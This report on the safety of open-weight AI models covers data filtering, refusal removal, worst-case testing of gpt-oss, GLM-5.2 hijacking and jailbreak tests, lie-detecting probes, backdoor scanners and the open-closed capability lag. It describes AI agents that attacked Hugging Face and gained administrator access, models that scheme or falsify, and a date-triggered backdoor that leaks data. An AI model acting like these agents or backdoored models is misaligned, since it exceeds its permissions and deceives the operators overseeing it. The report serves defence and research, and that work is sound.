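This matters less if a person could find and understand the same paper without the model's help. But experts are better than beginners at choosing what to search for and judging which results to trust, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody has directly tested whether a large model without knowledge of a subject uses search less effectively than one with it.

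The team also combined filtering with circuit breaking, a method that disrupts the activations associated with harmful subjects. This made the models much worse at using information in the prompt, but no combination withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and gave it the information. Training models on deliberately false biology gave no clear improvement over filtering alone, and it often made filtered models do better on the test.

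These models were much weaker than the leading ones, and the team trained them only until the unfiltered model got about half of the standard biology questions right. A more capable model might infer more from the harmless texts that remain after filtering. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI found one form of filtering ineffective for its open-weight gpt-oss models, but developers publish too little about their filters to explain why the results differ. The UK AI Security Institute still ranks training data among the most important ways to reduce the risk from an open-weight release. It also reports that Anthropic found filtering could reduce harmful abilities while preserving useful ones.

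### Skills, tendencies and aims

Filtering works best on knowledge that is precise and appears in relatively few documents, such as laboratory methods for altering a virus. A model can't easily deduce these methods from the remaining training data, and most users will never need them.

Hacking is different because it depends on general programming skill. A model that can find a flaw in a program to repair it can often find the same flaw for someone who wants to exploit it. A developer could remove examples of malicious software from the training data, but the model would still learn from ordinary code how programs work and fail. Removing the ordinary code too would make the model useless to programmers. Casper and colleagues list such overlapping abilities among the unsolved problems of filtering.

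Filtering also does little to change how a model tends to behave. Two groups removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs specific facts to explain a laboratory method, but not to be rude or go along with a harmful request. The model may even have to understand harmful behaviour to recognise and refuse it. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago similarly told the Financial Times that a filtered model might be too "naive" to notice malicious use.

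Filtering out dangerous facts addresses misalignment only indirectly, because misalignment concerns a model's aims, which filtering leaves unchanged. A model that knows little virology would be a poor assistant to a terrorist and would also have trouble making a virus for its own purposes, but it could still pursue its aims by other means. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 relied on programming skill and persistence, which no developer could filter out and still have a useful coding agent.

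Adding text to a model's training data may improve the model's aims more than removing text does. In the experiment Kim describes, adding text about well-behaved AI had this effect, but later training weakened the effect, which suggests that someone could deliberately remove it.

The tampering tests provide little evidence about misalignment because they measure only whether a model helps with harmful requests. They are also of little relevance to careless operators, who have no particular reason to weaken a model's good tendencies deliberately, though ordinary fine-tuning sometimes weakens safeguards by accident.

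### Testing a deliberately modified model before release

Since refusals will fail, a developer can assume that someone will remove them and ask how dangerous the model would then be. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

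For biology, the researchers trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it as an agent that solved security challenges. In both cases they went beyond testing refusals, because they tried to improve the model's dangerous skills as well as uncover those it already had. Web access also accounted for the weakness that O'Brien and colleagues found in filtering, since the model could look up information missing from its training data.

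The modified gpt-oss performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company rated below the "High" level of danger in its safety policy. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models, but it was not a substantial advance on them. Wallace and colleagues write that these results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

METR (2025) reviewed the methods within a deliberately narrow scope and made 17 recommendations. The review was a useful check on the experiments, but METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account.

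The results also depend on how well OpenAI's researchers attacked their own model. A company knows its model better than most attackers do and has far more computing power, so its attacks may be stronger than any an ordinary criminal could manage. But it has limited time for testing, while attackers can work on the same weights for years and use methods invented after release. The tests therefore give a well-informed estimate of the worst case but can't rule out a worse one.

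Comparing a new model with those already available can also let danger build up over many releases. Each release may add only slightly to the danger, but the next developer then compares its model with a more dangerous set of alternatives. If every model were 5% more capable than the last at something dangerous, 20 releases would raise that capability by a factor of 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7, without any single release appearing to matter much. Comparing each model with a fixed level of danger avoids this problem, provided that the developer doesn't move the level.

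Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of popular models and found that few other developers had reported doing anything similar. Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign in public documents that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models after removing the safeguards. A person close to Meta told the Financial Times that the company assesses what its open models can do, and withholds any that pose a "catastrophic" risk it can't sufficiently reduce. If those assessments include deliberately modified versions, publishing the methods and results would make them much more persuasive.

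### What remains to be solved

In their survey of the field, Casper and colleagues set out 16 open technical problems, which they group by stage in a model's life.

| Stage | Number of problems | Example of an open question |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the training data | 3 | Can a model learn dangerous abilities from harmless text? |
| Training against tampering | 3 | Can a model resist using harmful information that someone gives it? |
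| Testing modified models | 4 | Which attacks does a developer need to try, and which are redundant? |
| Releasing a model in stages | 3 | If a developer keeps some layers private, can outsiders reconstruct them? |
| Tracing models after release | 3 | Can a hidden mark in the weights survive later changes? |

Progress on the last group would help investigators even if safeguards kept failing. A watermark, an identifying pattern built into the weights, could show which model someone had altered and published. But ordinary changes, such as compressing a model or merging it with another, can currently make some watermarks undetectable. Casper and colleagues also point out that companies have limited incentives to work on any of this, since technical safeguards for open models will only ever resist limited tampering.

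A limited safeguard can still be worth having if it makes an attack take enough work. How much it helps depends on whether each attacker has to repeat that work. Once one person has removed a model's refusals and uploaded the result, everyone else can download it, so even a defence that took an expert a week to defeat might delay the public by little more than a week. The same would apply if someone restored the missing biology knowledge to a filtered model and shared the new weights. Removing such copies from hosting sites would only slow their spread.

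Refusals offer almost no protection against a determined person who holds the weights, and only a little against a casual user who can download an altered copy. Filtering the training data offers more protection, because its effects are harder to reverse and the first person to reverse them needs specialised data. That data is dangerous to share, so someone who had it might keep both it and the retrained model private. But filtering protects only against knowledge that a developer can identify in advance and remove without making the model much less useful.

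## What these tools offer people who run downloaded models in good faith

A hospital that downloads a model to help with its letters wants the model to behave and has no wish to remove its refusals, so it matters little to the hospital how easily a criminal could remove them in their own copy. Because the hospital runs the model itself, nobody else can switch off the hospital's precautions. It still has to worry about its own mistakes and about what other people may have done to the model or may send to it. Since it has the weights, it can look for these problems in ways that a customer of a closed service can't.

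### How a careful operator can end up with an unsafe model

Operators often fine-tune a general model on examples from their own field, which can weaken the model's safeguards even if every example is harmless. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) reports that Qi and colleagues saw this with Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of ordinary instructions and answers. Later research found that safety training often affects mainly the first few tokens of an answer, which makes it easy to disturb.

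Some harmless training examples weaken a model's safety more than others. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which He and colleagues selected ordinary examples that resembled harmful ones in the model's internal representations. Fine-tuning on them made the model less safe. A hospital employee checking such examples for dangerous content would find nothing to remove.

The effect of fine-tuning on safety varies among medical models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with their general counterparts and found no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning. Safety fell in Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe but rose consistently in UltraMedical. Developers can evidently avoid this loss of safety, but a hospital can't assume that medical training has made a model safer.

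An earlier holder may also have planted a backdoor. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an open-weight agent that researchers fine-tuned on pairs of conversations. The conversations in each pair were identical except that one had a system date in 2026 and an extra action that sent data to an outsider. The resulting agent leaked data when the system date was in 2026, but still gave the user its usual reply. Staff who checked only the replies would miss the leak, but they would see it in a log of the agent's actions. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that model files can also contain conventional malware that runs as soon as someone loads the model.

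When a developer corrects a flaw, the correction reaches only the operators who install it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add that many applications may share one base model and therefore its flaws. Operators who fine-tuned the old version have to repeat the fine-tuning and testing on the new one, which gives them a reason to delay updating.

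Tse and colleagues come from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, which develops the open-weight GLM models. They classify these problems as accidents. They leave loss of control out of their framework's list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. Z.ai has a commercial interest in that judgment, though they say they will add loss of control if the evidence changes.

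### Hijacking and jailbreaks in GLM-5.2

An agent that reads email may follow instructions an attacker has put there as if they came from its operator, which is called agent hijacking. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, tested how well Z.ai's GLM-5.2 resists this. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the model as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers without adding filters, as many operators might.

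CAISI built a simulated office and hid malicious instructions in its emails, calendar entries and documents. It tested four malicious tasks, and for each task and hiding place it used whichever of 31 public attacks had worked best in a separate trial. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then had an automated system invent attacks tailored to each model, for one task and one hiding place. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more of these attempts than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the American closed models.

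The second result is more useful to an operator, because a serious attacker will practise. Someone planning to attack a hospital's agent can download the same model and try thousands of emails on it in private, whereas the company running a closed service might notice the attempts.

CAISI also tried to jailbreak GLM-5.2 into helping with 30 openly malicious hacking requests. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. When nobody stated a malicious purpose, it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing a working attack on software. It answered sensitive questions about biology less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

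The American models had their developers' filters on in these tests, so the comparison reflects the filters as well as the models. A hospital could add its own filter, which might close part of the gap. It would have most reason to do so if patients could type into the system. But CAISI tested the model as Z.ai published it, and the hospital's own fine-tuning could make that model easier to hijack or jailbreak.

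### Monitoring internal activity

An operator can log an agent's actions whether the model is open or closed, but monitoring the model's activations requires access that closed services don't normally give. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this extra access helps catch an agent that works against its user.

The FAR.AI team trained probes to recognise statements that the model has reason to believe are false. They assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of them containing such a statement, and recorded activations at six layers. To monitor an agent, they paused it after each action and inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They supplied the answers "Yes" and "No" in turn and compared the probe's scores. If "No" scores as much more like a lie than "Yes", the agent has probably done something it shouldn't.

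One set of tests gave agents a hidden task alongside their assigned work and measured monitors by AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen bad action a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one. The best probe reached 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the text of the agent's actions. The improvement is small, but the probe takes far less compute to run.

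Probes had a clearer advantage in another test, where two models both denied having a particular hidden goal and only one was telling the truth. A monitor that read only the denials could not have told the honest model from the lying one. The probe caught 94% of the lies and raised a false alarm on 3% of the honest denials.

Results may well be worse in a hospital, because the agents in the first test misbehaved on researchers' instructions and most of the training transcripts were artificial. Cooney and colleagues had earlier found probes ineffective in a similar test with hidden goals, so success seems to depend heavily on the training data and the probe's design.

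A probe with a high AUROC can also miss many bad runs when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026) ran transcripts of agents built on Google's closed Gemini model through GLM-4.7-Flash, a small open-weight model, and used probes on the small model's activations to look for runs in which the Gemini agent had falsified something. The AUROC was 97.9%, but with the threshold set to flag 2% of innocent turns, the probes caught only 56.8% of the bad runs. At 1%, they caught 18.9%.

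### Searching for planted behaviour

Probes can also detect a backdoor as it takes effect. In Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, simple probes reached an AUROC above 99% on deliberately backdoored models, and researchers could build the probes without knowing the trigger. But an operator would prefer to find the backdoor before deploying the model.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft developed to detect backdoors. It needs only the model's files. The scanner first gives the model just the marker that normally precedes a user's message and has it continue in 510 different ways. Backdoored models tend to reproduce the examples used to plant the backdoor, often including the trigger. The scanner then collects recurring fragments and places each one in front of ordinary prompts.

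The scanner ranks the fragments by three signs of a real trigger. The model handles the trigger almost separately from the words that follow, its output usually becomes more predictable, and that output differs sharply from what it would have written without the trigger. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour, so the scanner doesn't have to recover all of it.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises tests in which the scanner caught 36 of the 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed response (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. A scanner that wrongly flagged 5% of clean models would still raise no false alarms in a sample that small about half the time (0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51). Backdoors with varied responses, such as writing insecure code, are harder to find, and Microsoft recommends the scanner as only one part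 of an operator's defences.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, search in a way that doesn't rely on the model reproducing its training examples. They take a second public model that they assume is clean, and fine-tune it to imitate the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the imitation doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. If hₛ and hᵣ are the activations of the suspect and the imitation at one layer, then the score for a new prompt x is

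score(x) = sum over layers of |hᵣ(x) − hₛ(x)|

A high score means that the suspect is doing something the imitation never learned. In one test, the suspect had learned to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts from most to least suspicious and graded the ranking, with 1 being perfect. A version of the score that compares only the direction of the activations got 0.78, against 0.18 for a random order. On a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, the method got only 0.40, against 0.17. Prompts related to the trigger also score highly, so they may give a clue to an operator who doesn't know what to look for. But even a clean model will have some prompt at the top of its list, so a person has to judge whether that prompt reveals a hidden behavior.

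An operator that finds a trigger may want to keep the model and remove the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) suggests this is difficult. The researchers planted triggers that made small models switch from English to French or German. They could identify the triggered prompts almost perfectly from features inside the models, but suppressing a feature that detected the trigger didn't always stop the switch. A hospital would usually do better to delete the model and download another.

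### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

An operator with a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning can subtract one set from the other and study the difference. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) found that the strongest patterns in this difference correspond to behaviours the model has newly acquired. They applied the method to commercial versions of OLMo, Llama and Qwen and could see what developers had emphasised in training, including mathematics, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. An operator could use it to check a model that a third party fine-tuned without publishing the training data.

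The method can also undo some kinds of protection. Zhong and Raghunathan examined models that had gone through "unlearning", training intended to erase a topic. They detected questions on the erased topics with up to 95% accuracy and steered a model to recover some of the erased information.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) applies a similar comparison to backdoors and shows how ordinary fine-tuning can cause false alarms. The original test flagged every model with a backdoor, but in one experiment it also flagged two of six clean models. Those two were unusual only because the researchers had trained them with smaller adjustments at each step. After the researchers rescaled the differences to a common size, the test flagged none of the six clean models and still caught every backdoor in that experiment. The models were small, and for one family the alarm threshold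 was based on a single clean model. A hospital that fine-tuned a model with unusual settings might trigger a false alarm.

To check whether the model still refuses what it should, the hospital needs to test it with the same harmful requests and hijacking attempts before and after fine-tuning. Comparing the weights won't show this. Testing is much simpler than any of the interpretability methods and also works with a closed model, if the service allows fine-tuning.

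### A deployment from download to operation

Suppose a hospital wants an agent to read referral letters, look up patients' records and draft replies. It downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on old correspondence. The table shows where the hospital could use each tool.

| Stage | What the hospital can do | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Download | Get the original developer's copy, and scan it for malware and backdoors | The hosting site if it scans its models, otherwise the hospital |
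| Before fine-tuning | Record how the model handles harmful requests and hijacking attempts | The hospital |
| After fine-tuning | Repeat those tests and compare the weights | The hospital |
| Before launch | Restrict what the agent can reach, and train a probe on the fine-tuned model | The hospital, with free data from researchers |
| Operation | Log actions and have staff review alarms | The hospital |
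| New version | Decide whether to switch, then repeat the earlier steps | The developer for the new model, the hospital for everything else |

The largest continuing cost may be staff time. If the agent takes 5,000 turns a day and a probe raises false alarms on 2% of them, staff will have 100 false alarms to review each day, which takes more than eight hours at five minutes each. The hospital could halve that work by setting the probe's threshold for a 1% false alarm rate. But if its probe performed like the one in *AgentDecept*, it would then catch only a third as many bad runs.

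The hospital would do better to limit what the agent can do. If only 500 of the 5,000 turns involve changing a record or sending something out, the hospital can monitor just those turns, which at a 2% false-alarm rate means ten false alarms and 50 minutes of work. Restricted permissions also protect against some backdoors. If the agent can send data only to approved addresses, a backdoor like the one in *SilentCall* will have trouble leaking anything elsewhere, even if no scanner finds it. The hospital doesn't need the weights for this, so some of its best protection would be equally available with a closed model.

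### Who is likely to use the tools

Researchers give away much of what an operator would need. Hollinsworth and colleagues released their training transcripts, and Haselhorst and colleagues released their code. But someone at the hospital would still have to record activations, train the probes, set the thresholds and decide what an odd result means. A small hospital or a town council probably doesn't have people who can do this, though a large technology company does. Smaller organisations also can't easily run the largest models themselves. CAISI, for example, used advanced data-centre chips for GLM-5.2. An operator that rents such a model from a cloud company may get only text back, in which case the cloud company would have to monitor the activations or provide access to them.

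The tools also need maintenance, because fine-tuning changes a model's activations. After fine-tuning, the operator should test the probe again and may have to retrain it. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) studied attacks that plant malicious instructions in an agent's stored memory. In every vulnerable model, successful attacks came with a telltale shift in how strongly the malicious text influenced the model, but the components that showed the shift most clearly differed between models. A monitor built around one model's components could therefore fail on another. The transcripts from Hollinsworth and colleagues make retraining easier, because whether a transcript contains a falsehood usually doesn't depend on which model reads it.

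Hosting sites could scan models before offering them, to protect even operators who never install any of these tools. A single scan would cover everyone who downloads that copy and spare thousands of operators from repeating the check. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their scanner with public collections of models in mind. A scan by the hosting site wouldn't help with damage that operators do later through their own fine-tuning.

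There is much less evidence that people use these tools than that the tools can work. Microsoft offers malware scanning for prominent models on Foundry, its platform for AI developers, but this checks for malicious code, not behaviour planted in the weights. The experiments with probes and backdoor scanners took place in research settings, so they don't show how many hospitals or companies run such tools on downloaded models. Google's use of probes in Gemini shows that a developer with a large research staff can deploy them, but it is weak evidence about what a hospital would do.

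## How much time the lead of closed models provides

Many control researchers expect closed models to show dangerous abilities first, which would give the world time to prepare. The amount of time depends mainly on the capability lag, which is how long an open-weight model takes to match a closed one. In July 2026 a British government institute measured a lag of four to seven months for hacking.

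### The argument from sequence

Suppose a company discovers that its new closed model can break into a corporate network without help. Its researchers can study how the model does this and which monitors catch it, while security teams use the model to find and repair the flaws it exploits. Governments can decide whether to let other developers release the weights of models with the same ability. By the time an open-weight model reaches that level, its developer knows what to test for and the likely victims are better protected.

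The published lag is a rough guide to the time available to prepare, because researchers measure it from one public release to another. Suppose a company first sees a new ability in its model in January and releases the model in March, and an open-weight model has the same ability in July. The published lag is four months, but outsiders would have six months to prepare if the company told them in January and two if they found out in May.

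The argument also assumes that closed models come first. This has held for hacking, an ability the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked since 2023. The most capable models in its tests have always been closed. The order is less clear for misaligned behaviour. Llama 3.1 405B had been public for months when researchers reported in December 2024 that it would scheme. A bad tendency can come from the way a developer trains a model, so the most capable model won't necessarily be the first to show it. Someone also has to think of a test that reveals the tendency, and by the time they do, the weights may already be public.

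### How researchers measure the lag

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by giving both the same tests and comparing the release dates of models that perform about equally well. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* (Dickson) cites Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of about a year. Epoch had seen no clear trend in the lag over the previous five years but expected it to be shorter for the next year's best open model. In a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote that the lag was under a year and had shortened.

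The most detailed recent measurement is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. AISI gave each model 70 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. Someone like a data analyst could do the easiest tasks, while the hardest required more than ten years' experience in security. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

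AISI also tested whether models could carry out a whole attack by themselves. In one simulated corporate network, an attacker must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of just under seven months. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier that had not been among the best at hacking. The range of four to seven months therefore applies to the best open-weight model, and others can be further behind.

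| Estimate | When | Lag | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2024 | About 12 months (range 5 to 22) | General ability |
| Bengio and colleagues | November 2025 | Under 12 months | General ability |
| AISI, internal tests | Open models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months | Hacking |
| AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Hacking |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Just over 4 months | Best open-weight models against the best American closed ones |

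The estimates differ partly because they come from different years and partly because they measure different things. AISI's two estimates of GLM-5.2's lag differ by nearly three months, even though both are for the same month. AISI puts less weight on the longer lag, which comes from tests on simulated networks, because it ran fewer of these than separate tasks and couldn't tell whether a model had stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it had trouble sticking to a long plan. But for anyone worried about loss of control, the ability to carry out a long plan may matter more than skill at separate tasks.

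A lag can also be measured only after an open-weight model has caught up. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 matched the models from February, but that doesn't show how long it would take to match those from April. If the same lag held, open-weight equivalents would arrive between August and November 2026, but AISI warns that its results don't predict this.

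Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Those two closed models still led on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack.

The lag can shorten while the difference in ability stays the same. If closed models improve by 2 points a month on some test and open-weight models are 10 months behind, the difference is 20 points. If closed models speed up to 4 points a month and the lag falls to 5 months, the difference is still 20 points, but defenders have half as long to prepare.

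Price also complicates the comparison. At the developers' advertised prices, one long run in AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run. Repeated runs help if success depends partly on luck, but not if the model stalls at the same step every time. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it thinks it may have slightly underestimated them.

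### Why the hacking figure doesn't apply to other abilities

AISI says its hacking tests can't be used to infer how far open-weight models lag in other abilities. One reason is that developers choose what to train for. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws, letting it practise in controlled environments. A computer can check whether an attack on a program worked, so a model can practise a great deal with little human help. Checking a method for growing a virus takes a laboratory and weeks of work. An open-weight developer might therefore catch up quickly in hacking but stay well behind in biology.

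Closed models might also have no lead in some areas of dangerous knowledge. If a closed developer filtered dangerous biology out of its training data and an open-weight developer didn't, the open-weight model might know more about it from the start.

Nobody has published a comparable estimate of the lag for the behaviours that control researchers worry about most, such as sabotaging work or evading oversight. That lag would be hard to measure because, while scores on a hacking test rise with skill, a model that sabotages nothing during a test may be well behaved, incapable of sabotage, or aware that it is being tested.

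### Distillation and theft

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them, and fine-tunes its own model to produce similar text. This doesn't require the stronger model's weights, so a competitor can do it through an ordinary customer account. The method can work very well. In early 2025 a model with only 7 billion parameters, distilled from DeepSeek R1, beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on several difficult mathematics tests.

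Distillation lets competitors use a closed model to improve their own from the day it goes on sale. The developer can make this harder by hiding the model's full reasoning, limiting how many questions a customer may ask and closing suspicious accounts. It could also keep the model to itself, but then outside researchers and defenders couldn't use it either. The measured lags already include the effect of any past distillation, so subtracting more time for it would count it twice. If closed developers became better at preventing distillation, the lag might grow.

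A distilled model imitates the stronger model's text but has its own weights and activations, so interpretability researchers can't assume that the two models compute their answers in the same way.

Theft would remove the lead for whoever has the weights. The estimates don't cover this because they all count from public releases. Dickson expects the financial motive for theft to grow as models become more capable. The commenter who cited *Superintelligence Strategy* under his post said the paper seems to assume that nothing can stop major states from building or stealing leading AI systems. A state that stole a model would probably keep it secret, so the public lag wouldn't change, but it would fall to zero if a thief posted the weights online.

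Control research can help protect the lead of closed models, because a company's own AI agents could help someone steal its weights. A company whose agents can gain administrator access to a research cluster, as OpenAI's did, will have trouble keeping its weights secure.

### New abilities from old weights

A commenter on Dickson's post pointed out that people can also draw new abilities from weights that are already public. Nesov (2024) had made the same argument the year before in *OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs*, and explained how this could mislead someone deciding whether to publish weights.

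Nesov thought that the open-weight models of September 2024, such as Llama 3.1 405B, did not seem capable of dangerous reasoning. But OpenAI had just released o1, which showed that further training could teach a model of roughly GPT-4's level to reason usefully at length. Other developers would find this training hard to copy if it required many human-labelled examples, but Nesov thought the next generation of chatbots might do the labelling instead. He also pointed to AlphaZero, a game-playing system that became very strong by using more computing power without additional data. If language models could learn in a similar way, many people could afford to apply the training to weights that were already public.

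He worried that a company might publish a large model that couldn't yet reason at length, and that outside evaluators would test it as it was and find nothing alarming. A few months later, the method for training models to reason at length would become cheap, and the same model, trained further, would pass a threshold that would have stopped its release.

He was right about the method, which had become cheap by February 2025. But the old weights mattered less than he feared, because DeepSeek had by then published R1, which already reasoned at length and was much cheaper to run than Llama 3.1 405B. Few people had a reason to upgrade an older model when they could download a better one.

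The danger would be greater if developers stopped publishing weights when they saw a serious threat, as predicted in the argument from sequence. The last open-weight models released would stay in circulation, and people would keep improving them. Open-weight models would still fall behind closed ones, since most people lack the computing power to train a new leading model from scratch, but they would improve beyond the level that evaluators measured.

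The commenter under Dickson's post proposed judging a release by how much computing went into the model and how well it predicts text, rather than by what it can currently do. Another replied that the second measure would never become popular in policy, and that a limit on computing would come too late for Llama 3. In the discussion of *OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs*, one participant thought evaluators would miss less as better training methods became known, because they could use those methods in their tests. Better tests would help with the next release, but not with weights that are already public.

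### The four objections and what happened next

Dickson's four objections concerned disclosure, agreed thresholds, developers' willingness to withhold weights, and government action. Later events have supported some of them more than others.

Companies have disclosed more than he expected. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported strengthening the safeguards on new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues add that the number of companies with published safety frameworks more than doubled that year, to at least 12. OpenAI has also published a detailed account of how its agents attacked Hugging Face.

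That account came late, though. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents about ten weeks after they began leaving notes for one another, which is more than half of a four-month lead. The delay mattered less to the public than this suggests, because OpenAI had not released the main model responsible and an open-weight equivalent was probably further away. But Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, so the case doesn't show that a company would report a danger nobody outside had noticed. The disclosures about biological weapons are better evidence that a company would.

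There are no agreed thresholds. Each company sets its own in its framework, and Tse and colleagues write that nobody has yet set out thresholds specific to open-weight models. They argue that the threshold for an open-weight model should be lower than for a closed model with the same abilities, partly because publication gives the weights to everyone at once, including teams that can remove the safeguards and share the result. A developer should therefore judge a model by the most that a well-funded group could get out of it.

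Their proposal compares the danger a release creates with society's ability to absorb it. The danger depends on what the model can do, who might misuse it and where people might run it. Society's ability to absorb it depends on defences such as computer security and checks on orders of synthetic DNA. A release crosses the threshold when the danger exceeds what those defences can handle. The approach is sensible, but it relies on overall judgment, without numbers, so two developers could apply it to the same model and disagree.

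Tse and colleagues also sort models into three zones. A developer can publish the weights of a green model, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and should suspend the release of a red one. The red lines come from a companion framework and include loss of control, which Tse and colleagues leave out of their own list of risks. They suggest lighter checks for models well below the best closed ones, which makes sense only while the best closed models are fairly safe. Once a closed model can do something catastrophic, an open-weight model that can do the same four months later is just as dangerous, no matter how much the best closed models have improved by then.

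GLM-5.3 is the clearest case of a developer withholding weights. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Z.ai said that its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious or critical, and it offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. It acknowledged that it couldn't control how people used or changed the model after publication.

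The delay shows that an open-weight developer will sometimes put off a release because of what a model can do, even when its competitors don't require it to. But two weeks would lengthen a four-month lead by only about an eighth. The partners could look for flaws and report them, but somebody still has to write each repair and users have to install it.

There is also no good evidence of what the two-week delay achieved. Tse and colleagues, who include Z.ai staff, write that the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations and preparations. Their only source is Z.ai's announcement from the day the delay began, and they don't say what the tests found, how many flaws the partners helped to fix, or whether Z.ai changed the model. Any safeguard trained into the weights during the delay would also be vulnerable to the usual removal methods.

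Dickson's prediction that some developers would keep publishing has held up well. In November 2025 Casper described capable open-weight models arriving every few weeks. In 2026 *Open Questions On Open Weights* reported that the industry expected such models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If developers do stop, it may be for commercial reasons. *Open Weight Durability* (2026) accepts that the leaders of these companies sincerely believe in openness, but suspects that they would publish less if that were more profitable. It doubts that companies still benefit as much as they did a few years ago from outside programmers building useful software around their open models. A halt for commercial reasons could lengthen the lead of closed models, but it could come at any time, regardless of what the models can do.

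Governments have acted, but less than the argument from sequence requires. Under a code of practice for the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable openly licensed models have to evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and protect them from intruders. Anyone who substantially changes a model's abilities or risks takes on the duties of a developer. This rule is workable for a company that sells a modified model, but much less so for an anonymous person who uploads one. A Chinese national standards committee has called on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users of the risks and state which uses they prohibit. The European and Chinese measures don't stop a developer from publishing a dangerous model's weights. In the United States, Axios reported in August 2026 that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to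 regulate open models.

Dickson doubted that governments could negotiate and pass a law within the lag, and this looks even less likely with a lag of four months than with one of twelve. But governments could pass a law in advance that requires certain tests and specifies which results would block a release. Then only the tests and the decision would have to fit into those few months. The law would still have to apply in the country where the developer works, and lawmakers would need to know which tests to require.

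### What research can deliver in a few months

Interpretability and control researchers can help most with the decision whether to release a model. They can test how dangerous it becomes when someone deliberately modifies it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues consider such tests necessary before any frontier release. The work is feasible in the time available, at least for small models. O'Brien and colleagues needed less than a day on two chips for each of their long fine-tuning attacks, so a team with a few dozen chips could run many variations in a week. Testing a leading model takes far more computing power, but its developer already has it.

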